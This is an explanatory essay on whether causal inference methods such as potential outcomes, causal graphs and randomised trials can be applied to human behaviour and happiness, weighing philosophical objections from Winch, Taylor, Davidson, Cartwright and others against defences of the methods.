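# Whether causal inference works for human behaviour and happiness

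## The question and the tools of causal inference

Causal inference is a set of methods for working out what would change if someone did something differently. According to Rickles (2025), in *Factors relevant to the validity of experiments in social settings*, its modern form draws on 1920s work on randomised experiments and path diagrams. Researchers now apply it to drugs, schooling, taxes and websites. Whether it also works for human behaviour and happiness is disputed.

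People who exercise tend to report being happier than people who don't. Exercise may make them happier, but good health may also make it easier both to exercise and to be happy. If good health explains the whole difference, a sick person who takes up jogging will not become happier as a result.

Causal inference about happiness is difficult partly because researchers often conflate different questions, which Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024) separate in *Causal inference on human behaviour*. The question "Why are some people happier than others?" is about causes but doesn't name any. Whether happiness predicts later health is a question about forecasting, and an insurer could use the answer without knowing whether happiness affects health. "Does exercise make people happier?" names a cause and an effect, but doesn't specify how much exercise, compared with what, for whom, or when happiness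 is measured.

### Potential outcomes

Maria's happiness at the end of a particular year may depend on whether she exercises during that year. Y(1) is how happy she would be then if she exercised, and Y(0) is how happy she would be if she did not. These are her potential outcomes. The causal effect of exercise on her happiness is the difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0). If she would rate her life 7 out of 10 with exercise and 6 without, the effect is one point.

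Maria will either exercise this year or not, so we can observe only one of the two numbers. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it.

He called one of them the scientific solution. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure of having seen both outcomes because nothing else that matters in the room has changed in the past second. This assumes that the response doesn't depend on when the test happens, and that the first test has no lasting effect that alters the second. Both assumptions are usually safe for a lamp, but neither is safe for Maria, who may have divorced and will be older and fitter by the time she tries her year without exercise.

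The other solution, the statistical one, estimates an average effect instead of Maria's. The average causal effect in a population is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over everybody. Data on people who exercise can help estimate the first term and data on people who don't can help estimate the second, so nobody has to be observed both exercising and not exercising in the same year. The two groups have to be comparable, though, and most methods of causal inference exist to make them so.

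An average effect can also hide large differences between people. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) describes an imaginary family of twenty in which ten members would die if everyone had a heart transplant and ten would die if nobody did. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Similarly, exercise could make half a population happier and the other half less happy by the same amount, and its average effect would be zero. Holland himself warned that if effects differ widely between people, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person.

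An effect is always relative to some alternative. Hernán and Robins call "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone spells out the comparison, for instance 150 mg by mouth every day for five years versus no aspirin. For exercise, the comparison might be three half-hour runs a week for a year versus carrying on as before.

### Seeing and doing

Potential outcomes define the quantity a researcher wants to estimate. Many researchers also draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to show what might distort the estimate. A simple graph of exercise, health and happiness has one arrow from health to exercise, because ill people exercise less, and another from health to happiness, because ill people are generally less happy. Health is then a confounder, a common cause that makes exercise and happiness go together even if neither affects the other. The disputed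 question is whether there should also be an arrow from exercise to happiness.

The arrows a researcher leaves out of a causal graph matter more than the ones included. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that drawing an arrow only allows for a possible influence, while omitting it claims that the influence is zero. A researcher who draws no arrow from money to exercise is assuming that money does not directly affect who exercises.

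Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, also gave the field its notation for the difference between seeing and doing. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X holds. If X is exercise and Y is happiness, it is the share of happy people among those who exercise in a survey. P(Y | do(X)) is the share who would be happy if someone made everybody exercise, whatever their health. On the graph, this means erasing every arrow that points into exercise and keeping the rest, because people's health no longer affects whether they exercise.

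The two notations describe the same thing. The probability of being happy under do(exercise) is the probability that Y(1) is "happy", so the average causal effect is P(Y | do(exercise)) − P(Y | do(no exercise)). In *Challenges in Statistics*, Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) treat graphs and potential outcomes as different languages for the same reality, each more convenient in some settings than in others.

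### A gap of 24 points from nothing

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, exercise has no effect on anyone's happiness. Half the adults are healthy. Of these, 80% exercise, and the share who are happy is 70% among both exercisers and non-exercisers. Of the unhealthy half, 20% exercise, and the share who are happy is 30% in both groups.

| | Exercise | Do not exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 400 people, 280 happy (70%) | 100 people, 70 happy (70%) |
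| Unhealthy | 100 people, 30 happy (30%) | 400 people, 120 happy (30%) |
| All | 500 people, 310 happy (62%) | 500 people, 190 happy (38%) |

A survey without a question about health would show that 62% of exercisers are happy, compared with 38% of everyone else. This 24-point gap arises even though exercise makes nobody in the town happier, because four in five exercisers are healthy and only one in five of the others are. Surveying a million such people would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

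The remedy is to compare like with like and then average in the right proportions. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive it from two things that stay the same when someone intervenes on exercise. One is the share of people who are healthy to begin with. The other is the chance of being happy for a person of given health who does or does not exercise. With Z for health, those two facts give the adjustment formula:

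P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over each value z of Z.

For the town, the calculation runs:

- If everyone exercised: 70% × 0.5 + 30% × 0.5 = 50% happy.
- If nobody exercised: 70% × 0.5 + 30% × 0.5 = 50% happy.

The difference is zero, which is correct. The raw survey figure for exercisers used the same 70% and 30% but weighted them by the mix of health among exercisers (0.8 and 0.2) instead of in the whole town. The weighting accounts for all 24 points of the raw difference.

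The formula can also return an effect other than zero. If exercise raised the chance of happiness by five percentage points in both health groups, the survey would show that 67% of people who exercise are happy, against 38% of those who don't. The adjustment would reduce this 29-point gap to the true effect of five points.

The formula was right for this town because health came first and affected exercise. If instead exercise made people healthy and health made them happy, every number in the table could stay the same. Exercise would then raise the share of healthy people from 20% to 80%, which would raise the share of happy people from 38% to 62%. That whole 24-point increase would be an effect of exercise, and adjusting for health would remove it by blocking the route through which exercise works. Both accounts fit the same 1,000 survey forms equally well, so choosing between them takes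 outside knowledge, such as whether the survey recorded health before or after people took up exercise. Pearl's general rule is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test.

Some causal explanations do predict different patterns in the data. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* works through an invented survey of exercise, weight and use of the website Reddit. Overweight people and everyone else use the site at the same rate, about 14%, while both extra weight and use of the site go with less exercise. If exercise caused both, weight and Reddit use would be correlated. They aren't, so the data rule out that graph. Even this conclusion assumes that no two influences cancel exactly.

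In real life, exercise and health probably affect each other, and measurement is poor. Suppose one in five people in the town, at random, misreport their health. Adjusting for reported health then leaves a gap of 17.6 points, so the correction removes barely a quarter of the error. Bailey and colleagues give a similar example from real life. People who respond to health advice differ from those who don't in how attentive they generally are to their health, and controlling for income, education and other habits does not capture this difference.

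Randomising solves all these problems at once. If a coin toss decides who exercises, each group gets about 250 healthy and 250 unhealthy people. In each group, 175 of the healthy and 75 of the unhealthy are happy, which is 50% overall. Chance would shift the figures a little, and in a trial of this size a gap of up to six percentage points either way would be unremarkable. The formula removes the arrow from health to exercise only in the calculation, but randomising removes it in the town itself, along with any arrows to exercise from sleep, money, temperament and anything else nobody thought to ask about. That is why Pearl, Glymour and Jewell say a randomised trial needs no adjustment, though they add that real trials have problems when people drop out or ignore their instructions.

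Researchers can sometimes randomise things that seem impossible to randomise. In *Happiness and Causal Inference*, published in *Chance*, the statistician Howard Wainer proposed an experiment on school success and happiness. Researchers would give students an exam, take 15 points off the marks of a randomly chosen half, add 15 to the marks of the rest, and measure how the students' happiness changed. Wainer notes in a footnote that the experiment varies whether marks are above or below what the student expected, which is not the same as doing well or badly.

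### What the methods assume

The methods need four assumptions, set out here for exercise. Randomising guarantees only the first.

- No unmeasured confounding: among people who are alike in everything the researcher has adjusted for, who exercises is unrelated to how happy each would be with or without it.
- A well-defined treatment: "exercise" refers to one thing, or to several things with the same consequences, so a daily walk and marathon training cannot share the label if they affect happiness differently.
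- No interference: one person's exercise does not affect another person's happiness, which fails if Maria's running leaves her husband alone every evening.
- Relations that stay put: changing exercise from outside leaves the way happiness depends on exercise and health as it was, so that people who exercise because a researcher told them to respond like people who chose to.

In practice, adjustment also requires every kind of person to appear in both groups. If no unhealthy person ever exercised, there would be nobody to compare with the unhealthy people who don't exercise.

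A drug trial needs the same four assumptions as research on people, but they don't hold equally often in both. Cinelli and colleagues write that leaving some space between plots was enough to prevent interference in agricultural experiments, but that interference is often the rule in social settings. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that the fourth assumption can fail when a treatment changes a patient's behaviour in other ways or changes how the patient reports the outcome. For example, a volunteer who knows that a study is about exercise and mood might report a better mood without feeling any different.

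### How researchers measure happiness

In the town, a person was either happy or not. Actual studies use questionnaires, and these ask about two rather different things.

One is life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". Psychologists often prefer to ask several questions, because a slip on a single answer then matters less. The best-known set is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have got the important things they wanted, and that they would change almost nothing if they lived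 it over again. Totals run from 5 to 35, with 20 as the neutral point.

The other is how people have been feeling lately. Survey respondents report how happy or anxious they felt yesterday, or how often they felt various emotions over the past few weeks. Researchers usually score positive and negative feelings separately, since a person can have a lot of both or little of either. In a common questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule of 1988, people rate how strongly they feel each of ten positive and ten negative feelings.

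The choice of measure can change the answer. A hard training plan might make someone feel worse in the evenings but more satisfied with their life. The wording of a measure matters too. The ten positive words in the 1988 Positive and Negative Affect Schedule include "active" and "strong" but not "happy", so a study that used the schedule could find that exercise improves people's feelings partly because exercisers feel active.

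With a numerical scale, the causal effect of exercise is the average score if everyone exercised minus the average if nobody did. All of these scores are constructs, which researchers infer from answers and cannot observe directly. It is an open question whether they amount to a single thing called happiness that could be a cause or an effect.

### Three positions

Sceptics hold that causal methods work for stable physical systems but fail for people, because people are complex and react to what others say about them, and because constructs such as happiness are loosely defined. Defenders reply that the methods depend only on assumptions that a researcher can state and argue for, whether the subject is a lamp or a person. A third group thinks that someone deciding whether to take up exercise often doesn't need to settle the question, because a correlation can be enough reason to act.

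## The case that causal explanation suits people poorly

Sceptics make three arguments. The first is that people act for reasons, and a reason may not be a cause. The second is that social life lacks the stable mechanisms that make planets and engines predictable. The third is that researchers and governments lose something by looking for causes at all.

### Reasons and causes

Wilhelm Dilthey, a German philosopher of the late nineteenth century, thought that explaining nature and understanding people were different kinds of inquiry. An engineer who wants to know why a pipe burst looks for the conditions that made it burst, while someone who wants to know why Maria took up running usually asks her and hopes for an answer that makes sense of her decision. Taylor's 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* takes up Dilthey's view that the study of people always involves interpretation.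 Taylor uses "interpretation" to mean bringing out the sense of something that looks confused or contradictory, as a reader does with a difficult text.

The British philosopher Peter Winch had argued along similar lines in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). In *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, Lagerspetz and Ahlskog explain his point that a physicist doesn't ask particles what they think of their behaviour, but people always have some idea of what their actions mean, and that idea is a central reason why they act. One of Winch's examples was that a cross on a slip of paper is a vote only if the society holds elections and the person making the cross has some grasp of what it is for.

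A film of someone running round a field at six in the morning also wouldn't show whether she was training for a race or serving an army punishment. Identical movements could have opposite effects on her happiness. A researcher who records both as "exercise" violates the assumption of a well-defined treatment, so causal methods can already accommodate the warning in this part of Winch's case.

Rules also make some actions what they are. When a couple exchange vows in front of a registrar, the ceremony is what getting married consists in, not a cause of it. Philosophers call this relation constitutive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* gives the example of a T-shirt with yellow bananas on it. The bananas don't cause the shirt to have yellow shapes on it, but they may well cause a waitress to stare. A wedding can likewise have effects, so whether it made the couple happier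 remains a causal question.

Taylor went further than Winch. He described people as self-interpreting animals, for whom nothing has a meaning apart from how they interpret it. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* he adds that when people come to understand themselves better, they change what they were trying to understand. A man might call himself content with his job, then realise that he had merely given up hoping for a better one. He will probably feel differently about the job from then on, so he has done more than correct a mistaken description of his feelings. Reading about research findings can change people in the same way.

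None of this shows that a reason cannot be a cause. Philosophers of the 1950s and early 1960s had a separate argument for that:

1. A cause is logically distinct from its effect.
2. A reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. A driver raises his arm in order to signal a turn, and "in order to signal" doesn't name some earlier event. It tells us what the arm-raising was.
3. So a reason is not a cause.

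They also argued that causal claims seemed to imply generalisations. If a rock broke this window, similar rocks should break similar windows. But as the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out, saying that a man did something because of a threat doesn't imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Such views were so common that, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many philosophers denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gave a cause of Gilbert's kneeling.

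### Davidson's reply

The American philosopher Donald Davidson broke this consensus with a 1963 essay, later reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). His main point was that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In one of his examples, a man exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help. All of that could be true even if he only goes to the gym for the company. According to Davidson, the difference between "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" and "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight" is that in the second case the desire and the belief caused the exercise.

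Understanding alone can't tell us which motive the man acted on, since both make equally good sense of what he did. Which motive someone acts on also affects what they do later. If Maria runs mainly to see a friend, she will probably stop when the friend moves away, but if she runs to lose weight, she probably won't. To find out which reason moved her, we have to find out what she would have done without it, and potential outcomes were designed to express that question.

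Davidson answered the objection about logical distinctness by separating events from descriptions of them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but it doesn't follow that the fire had no cause. We often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause, as when we call an injury a burn. So when we call the driver's arm movement a signal, we could be saying both what he was doing and what led him to do it.

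His answer about laws was similar. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Any law covering the two events would describe them in other terms. Likewise, any laws covering reasons and actions may be neurological, chemical or physical.

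Davidson also considered the objection that people know their own reasons without evidence, whereas causes have to be discovered. He agreed that people seldom need evidence about their own reasons but thought they could still be wrong, especially when they have two motives and one is more flattering. Someone who poisons a suffering man may believe she did it to spare him pain when she did it to get him out of the way. If people can be wrong about their reasons, asking them why they exercise is useful but doesn't settle why they do.

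Davidson argued partly by elimination. He thought that, of the available accounts, only a causal one promised to explain the "because". Someone could still produce a better account. Most philosophers of action have nevertheless sided with him, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* reports that many now regard his view as obvious.

### Causes without strict laws

If reasons are causes, psychology might seem to need laws like those of physics. In a 1970 essay, "Mental Events", Davidson argued that it could never have them. He began with three principles that seem to conflict:

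- Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones. Perceptions and decisions helped to sink the battleship *Bismarck*.
- Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair.
- No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

Davidson reconciled them by holding that each mental event is also a physical event. Maria's decision to go for a run is an event in her body, and a physical law may cover it when it is described in physical terms. But no law links decisions to run with one kind of bodily event, because next week's decision might be a different kind of physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one set of events, and anomalous because those events fall under no strict law when we describe them in mental terms.

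Davidson denied that there are such laws because he thought we can't attribute beliefs one at a time. Suppose we try to define believing that there is life on Mars purely by behaviour, as answering "Yes" when asked whether there is. That works only if the person understands English, understood the question and answered sincerely, and each of those conditions is itself mental. Any condition we add to fix the definition brings in another mental one. We have to fit each belief to the person's other beliefs and desires and assume that he is broadly rational, whereas measuring length or temperature has no such requirement. Davidson didn't consider this argument a proof.

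He did think rough generalisations were useful. If a kind of mental event has usually accompanied a kind of physical event, we often have good reason to expect it to do so about as often in future. Some generalisations, such as those in physics, can be made more exact by adding conditions stated in the same vocabulary. We could add "unless they are injured" and "unless they hate it" to "People feel better after exercise", but we would never complete the list of exceptions in everyday words about exercise and feelings.

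Davidson's argument helps defenders of causal inference more than it helps sceptics. It allows that mental events can be causes, and that we can say so without knowing a law. The average effect of exercise in a trial was never a law anyway. The argument does give sceptics a principled reason to expect that psychology will never be exact, but this doesn't sharply separate people from the rest of nature. Davidson points out that a description of the weather, such as "a cool, cloudy day with rain in the afternoon", also has only a remote connection with the terms of precise physical laws. His argument also depends on how we attribute beliefs and desires, so it applies directly to life satisfaction, which is a judgement, and less clearly to whether someone woke up in a good mood.

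### Machines that produce regularities

Davidson assumed that strict laws underlie every cause. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright doubts even this. She argues in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* (1999) that regular behaviour is rare and depends on special arrangements, which she calls nomological machines ("nomological" means "to do with laws"). Such a machine has parts with stable capacities, in a fixed arrangement and a stable environment. When it runs repeatedly, it produces the regular behaviour that scientists write down as a law. She qualifies each "fixed" and "stable" with "enough", so the definition allows for degrees.

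Cartwright's first example is a planet going round the sun. The parts are two bodies of mass M and m, a distance r apart, which pull on each other with a force of size GmM/r², where G is a constant. If nothing else interferes, the planet follows an ellipse. The absence of interference, which she calls shielding, is part of the machine. The orbit of Uranus failed to match the predictions because astronomers had left out the pull of another planet, Neptune.

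A car engine fits the same description. Bolts hold the parts in place, a casing keeps out dirt, and the engine repeats its cycle thousands of times on a single journey. The parts also have to be arranged correctly. Cartwright remarks that resistors and capacitors thrown together in a paper bag won't conduct a current.

A marriage is much harder to see this way. The parts are two people whose habits and wishes change over the years, partly because of each other. Nothing shields them from redundancy, illness or a difficult relative. The marriage also happens only once, so the couple can't go back to the start and try having children later. A school is somewhere in between. Its timetable and rules stay much the same from year to year and a new class arrives each autumn, but teachers leave, the intake changes, and what happens in a classroom depends on what happened at home. The bell rings on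 schedule, but a new reading scheme may not raise marks every time.

Cartwright's contrast between scientific and everyday capacities suggests a further difficulty for research on happiness. Physicists can tell that a particle is charged without waiting to see it repel another one. They also know exactly how strong its force is and how to combine that force with others. None of this holds for irritability, one of her examples. An irritable person shows it in a hundred different ways, and we know she is irritable only because we see them. Many ideas about happiness are like irritability in this respect. Loneliness and debt both make people unhappy, but there is no accepted rule for working out how unhappy a lonely person in debt will be. Economists do have rules for combining influences, often by adding them up, but Cartwright thinks the evidence for such rules is far less clear than it is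 in physics.

Even a well-understood capacity can have opposite results in different arrangements. Taxes normally raise prices, but the economist Harold Hotelling worked out a model in which they can lower them. The model has two goods, and the government taxes one of them by an amount t per unit. The change in the taxed good's price is

dp₁ = t × A / D,

where D is always positive and A depends on how supply and demand for each good respond to the quantities of both. If A is positive, the tax raises the price, and if A is negative, the tax lowers it. With only one good, the price always rises. So "taxes raise prices" describes what taxes do in common arrangements, and someone who knew only that sentence could get the direction wrong in an unusual one. Exercise may similarly cheer up most people and make life worse for someone who already trains compulsively.

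In *The Well-Being Machine*, a 2018 essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, Sarah Perry applies Cartwright's idea to well-being. The claim "Exercise reduces the symptoms of depression" relates an input to an output. It leaves out what happens in the body and mind of a person who exercises, so it gives no clue about when the relation will fail. Perry quotes a later paper in which Cartwright criticises official lists of "What Works" for this reason. A list based on trials in one or two places suggests that a policy will work elsewhere unless something special goes wrong. Cartwright thinks that, without information about the underlying structure, a policy's place on the list gives people elsewhere negligible reason to use it.

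"Negligible" seems too strong. If a programme worked in two ordinary towns, that is surely some evidence that it would work in a third that resembles them. But her argument does shift the burden of proof to whoever says the towns are alike in the ways that matter. It doesn't invalidate the original trials, because a researcher can randomise exercise in one town and measure its average effect there, whether or not it would have the same effect next year.

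### Pushing and persuading

Cartwright has a more basic doubt, about the word "cause". She thinks we understand activities such as scraping, burning, pushing and eating better than we understand causation in general. Perry extends the point to persuading and seducing, which may have little in common with one billiard ball hitting another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this family of views "thickism", because verbs such as "push" give a thick, or detailed, description of what happens. On a thickist view, a push contains no separate ingredient of causation that could be studied on its own.

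Suppose one friend pushes Maria into a swimming pool and another persuades her to jump in. In both cases, she would have stayed dry without the friend. The potential-outcomes definition requires only this, so it can apply to both the push and the persuasion, but it doesn't capture how they differ. A push works even on someone who doesn't speak the language, while persuasion works only if Maria understands what her friend says, and it may fail a second time because she remembers how cold the water was.

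Cartwright's practical worry is that people change what they mean by "cause" partway through an argument. She accepts that single cases can support causal claims. If someone swallows poison, takes something to make them vomit and survives, we may have good grounds to say that vomiting saved them, but we would need different grounds to say that the treatment saves most people. She calls it "science by pun" to gather evidence for "cause" in one sense and draw conclusions about it in another. This is a good objection to careless use of the word, but a researcher who states what is being compared, for which people and over what period has already answered most of it.

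### What the search for causes costs

The sociologist Andrew Abbott objected to causal research for a different reason. He thought it had driven out description. Perry quotes his complaint, in the 1998 paper "The Causal Devolution", that sociologists refuse to publish purely descriptive articles, however sophisticated or important. Yet companies pay millions for market research that describes society in great detail. Abbott thought sociologists' contempt for description had helped push sociology out of public view.

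A good description of happiness might show when in the week people feel worst, or how contented people in their seventies live differently from contented people in their twenties. It could also improve causal research, as describing the healthy and the unhealthy separately did for the invented town. Perry cautions against treating description as the safe option, because many of the famous descriptive studies that founded modern psychology were fascinating but have not stood up to later scrutiny.

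The philosopher Michael Huemer worries about how people act on their causal beliefs. In "In Praise of Passivity" (2012), which Perry also discusses, he compares policymakers to eighteenth-century doctors who bled their patients. The doctors didn't understand the body, and their typical treatment was worse than none. Huemer thinks governments understand society about as poorly, and that even when things improve after a new policy, they can't tell whether the policy was responsible or what harm it did elsewhere. He concludes that in marginal cases they have a duty not to intervene.

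Huemer also suggests that people may intervene anyway because they want to feel that they are reducing poverty, which differs from wanting to reduce it. Strong beliefs about what works are enough to give someone that feeling, but reducing poverty takes true ones. He proposes judging which of the two people want by how much effort they put into finding out what works.

One of Perry's examples of ignorant intervention is rent control. In an ordinary market, low rents may be a sign of plentiful housing. Ordering rents to be low doesn't create plentiful housing, and landlords may build less. The policy confuses observing low rents with imposing them. Causal inference is meant to prevent this error, so the example supports more careful causal reasoning.

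The comparison with bloodletting also helps Huemer less than it seems to. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients whose doctors had bled them early with others whose doctors had waited, and found that bleeding did far less good than its supporters believed. He didn't need to understand what caused pneumonia to learn this. Not knowing how an intervention works is a reason to test it before relying on it, and only sometimes a reason to do nothing. It doesn't give Maria a default, because not exercising this year is also a course of action.

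### The critique of causal graphs

Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues, who build computational models themselves, argue in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (2025) that each science has its own way of talking about causes. They think general-purpose causal graphs, which draw causes as arrows, are a poor substitute for it.

In this argument, physics is the ideal. Maxwell's equations describe how electric currents and fields affect each other. Suppose we add a current J to them, multiplied by a number τ that runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The effect of the current on the magnetic field B is then ∂B/∂τ, the rate at which B changes as τ increases. The equations already contain every causal claim a physicist might want to make about the system, including the size and direction of each effect, which is much more than an arrow from "current" to "magnetic field"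 would contain.

Biology has no such complete description. Kungurtsev and colleagues point out that no supercomputer could model even one cell from its basic biochemistry, and that countless outside influences affect a human body over a lifetime. Social science is harder still, because cells make up brains, brains produce thoughts, and people with thoughts make up societies. Kungurtsev and colleagues put less trust in a graph fitted to a subject's data the further that subject is from having equations of its own.

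Kungurtsev and colleagues object that a method that learns a graph from data normally assumes the researcher has measured every common cause, which almost never holds outside a laboratory. Each graph also implies that certain variables are unrelated once others are held fixed, and researchers can test this against the data. Kungurtsev and colleagues say they couldn't find a single paper using real data in which the graph passed all such tests.

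The complaint about unmeasured common causes is serious, and Pearl concedes much of it when he says that every causal conclusion rests on an untestable assumption. The complaint about failed tests is weaker, because a test at the usual 5% level rejects a true claim one time in twenty. If a correct graph implied twenty independent claims, all twenty would pass only about 36% of the time. Both complaints apply mainly to software that infers the graph from data, so they barely apply to a researcher who randomises exercise.

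Using physics as the standard is also a problem because nobody has equations for happiness that a graph could replace. For such subjects, Kungurtsev and colleagues recommend looking for agreement among many kinds of evidence, and their best example is smoking. Researchers couldn't ethically assign people to smoke for decades, so statisticians checked one possible confounder after another, biochemists identified carcinogens in the smoke, and laboratory workers studied what tar does to lung tissue. It took a long time, but together they made a convincing case for a causal conclusion about a human habit, which is evidence against the view that such conclusions are impossible.

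For psychology, the critics would add hermeneutics, the study of how people interpret meaning, which brings the argument back to Dilthey. They note that different kinds of psychotherapy seem to help about equally, although the theories behind them contradict each other. They infer that each theory has a "hermeneutic truth", meaning that it gives patients and therapists a story they find compelling. That may be right, but the therapies might also share some ingredient that isn't central to any of the theories, such as an hour a week with a sympathetic listener. Either way, "psychotherapy helps" is a causal claim, and researchers can support it by comparing people who have therapy with people who don't. Kungurtsev and colleagues don't want to abandon causal methods, which they call useful, but they say that researchers overstate the results.

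### No causes, hidden causes or local causes

A sceptic who says that causal inference fails for people could mean that there are no causes to find, that the causes exist but nobody can find them, or that they are too local to be useful. These claims need different evidence, and the first is incompatible with the other two.

The old argument that reasons aren't causes was meant to show that there are no causes, at least where people act intentionally, but Davidson's reply removed most of its support. A newer puzzle about social facts leads to a similar conclusion. Faller, in *Are There Really Social Causes?*, discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of someone putting coins into a vending machine and getting a drink. Worthless copies of the same size and weight would have worked just as well, so the coins' value apparently did nothing. Being money depends on the surrounding society,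 as do being married and being unemployed, so perhaps none of these can be a cause.

Suppose a clerical error means that a couple's marriage was never legally valid, and nobody ever finds out. Their happiness would presumably be the same, because they are affected by living together, making promises and believing they are married, rather than by the marriage's legal validity. This suggests that a study of "the effect of marriage" should say which of these it is about, though each can still affect how happy someone is. Faller himself defends social causes by locating many of them in society as a whole. That solves the philosophical puzzle but makes research harder, since a researcher can compare thousands of marriages but has only one whole society of any given kind.

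Huemer and the critique of causal graphs support the claim that causes exist but nobody can find them. Randomising avoids the problem of unmeasured common causes, so this claim is strongest for things that nobody can randomise, such as divorce. Abbott complains that sociologists neglect description. They could be doing so even if every causal claim they published were true, so the complaint is not an argument that causes can't be found, though it is sometimes read as one.

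Cartwright's machines and Davidson's rough generalisations support the claim that causes are local. So does what remains of the argument from meaning, because if an action's meaning depends on local customs, its effects may too. Fix (2020), in *Rethinking Causation in the Social Sciences*, uses education and income as an example. Americans with more education tend to earn more, but a scientist with a doctorate who went to live among hunter-gatherers would probably not get a larger share of the food for having one. Fix thinks social scientists should therefore write "x causes y, given culture z", and he complains that they usually leave out the culture.

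The sceptics' most defensible claim is that the causes of behaviour and happiness are local, which concedes that causes exist and that researchers can find them. Some effects may also be more local than others. Exercise could raise people's spirits partly through bodily changes that occur almost everywhere and partly through the admiration that fit people receive only in some places. Without knowing how much each contributed, a researcher could measure the total effect correctly in one city and still have little idea what it would be in another.

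## The case that causal methods carry over to people

Defenders point out that hardly any of the people who developed causal inference were working on physics, and that several were studying people. This contradicts a common assumption among sceptics that physicists built the methods for things like planets and engines, and that social scientists borrowed them later.

### Where the methods came from

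The American geneticist Sewall Wright published his method of path analysis in 1921. He drew arrows from causes to effects, then used the correlations between variables to work out how strong each influence was. He used the method early on to find out how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coats came from heredity. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician writing about field trials, gave each plot of land a list of potential yields, one for each variety of crop, only one of which could actually be harvested. R. A. Fisher argued for assigning treatments to plots at random while he was working at an English agricultural research station.

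In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo argued that an equation in economics should describe a hypothetical experiment, such as what households would spend if someone set their incomes. Donald Rubin was working for a company that ran school and college tests when he extended potential outcomes to studies without randomisation, in a 1974 paper in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. Pearl came to the subject as a computer scientist who wanted machines to reason with uncertain information. Papineau (2021), in *The Causal Structure of Reality*, suggests that people have inferred causes from social statistics since at least Émile Durkheim's 1897 study of suicide.

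A better objection is that people, unlike barley, can react to being in an experiment. Shan, Taylor and Williamson (2023), in *Epistemic causality and its application to the social and cognitive sciences*, point out that once a fertiliser trial is under way, the only thing left to happen is the plants' response. They contrast this with a policy that favours disadvantaged pupils. Better-off parents may see their children losing ground and act to protect their advantage, perhaps by paying for tutors. The policy then changes the results of children it wasn't aimed at, which violates the assumption of no interference. A researcher can sometimes avoid this by assigning whole towns to the policy instead of single pupils, but that takes many more pupils and a lot of cooperation.

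### Physics without causes

Another weakness in the sceptics' picture is that it is not obvious that physics deals in causes at all. Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, pointed out that the word "cause" never occurs in gravitational astronomy. An astronomer who knows where the sun and planets are tonight, and how fast they are moving, can use the same equations to calculate where they will be in a century and where they were a century ago. The earlier and later positions determine each other equally, so nothing in the mathematics marks one as the cause and the other as the effect. Ismael's *Causal Content and Global Laws* quotes Russell's remark that "there is merely a formula".

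Russell also attacked the principle "same cause, same effect". Suppose someone puts a penny in a ticket machine. A ticket usually comes out, but an earthquake might upset the machine first, so the penny alone doesn't guarantee the ticket. To guarantee it, the cause would have to include the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. A description that complete covers so much of the world that the same situation will probably never happen again. Russell granted that rough regularities are useful when a science is young. "Unsupported things fall" was a step towards the law of gravitation, but physicists went on to ask how fast things fall, and found that this depends on shape, air density, latitude and altitude. He concluded that the law of causality survives only because people wrongly suppose it does no harm.

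If Russell was right that physics has no causes, the sceptics have the contrast between physics and people backwards. The critics of causal graphs had to add a switch that turns a current on before they could get a causal claim out of Maxwell's equations, which they thought already contained every causal claim a physicist might want. The question of what the current would change arose only when they added the switch.

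The best-known reply to Russell came from the same Cartwright whose nomological machines helped the sceptics. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agreed with him that nobody can derive causes from the equations of physics, but denied that we can do without them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some strategies work and others don't. People building a canal through malarial country found that spraying oil on the swamps stopped the disease from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets was useless.
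2. This was a fact about the world. It didn't depend on the builders' theories, on how much they wanted to stop malaria or on what the oil cost.
3. Laws of association, which include the equations of physics, tell us only how often things go together. Two worlds could have all the same laws of association and still differ in which strategies work.
4. So the difference between good and bad strategies depends on something more, which Cartwright calls causal laws.

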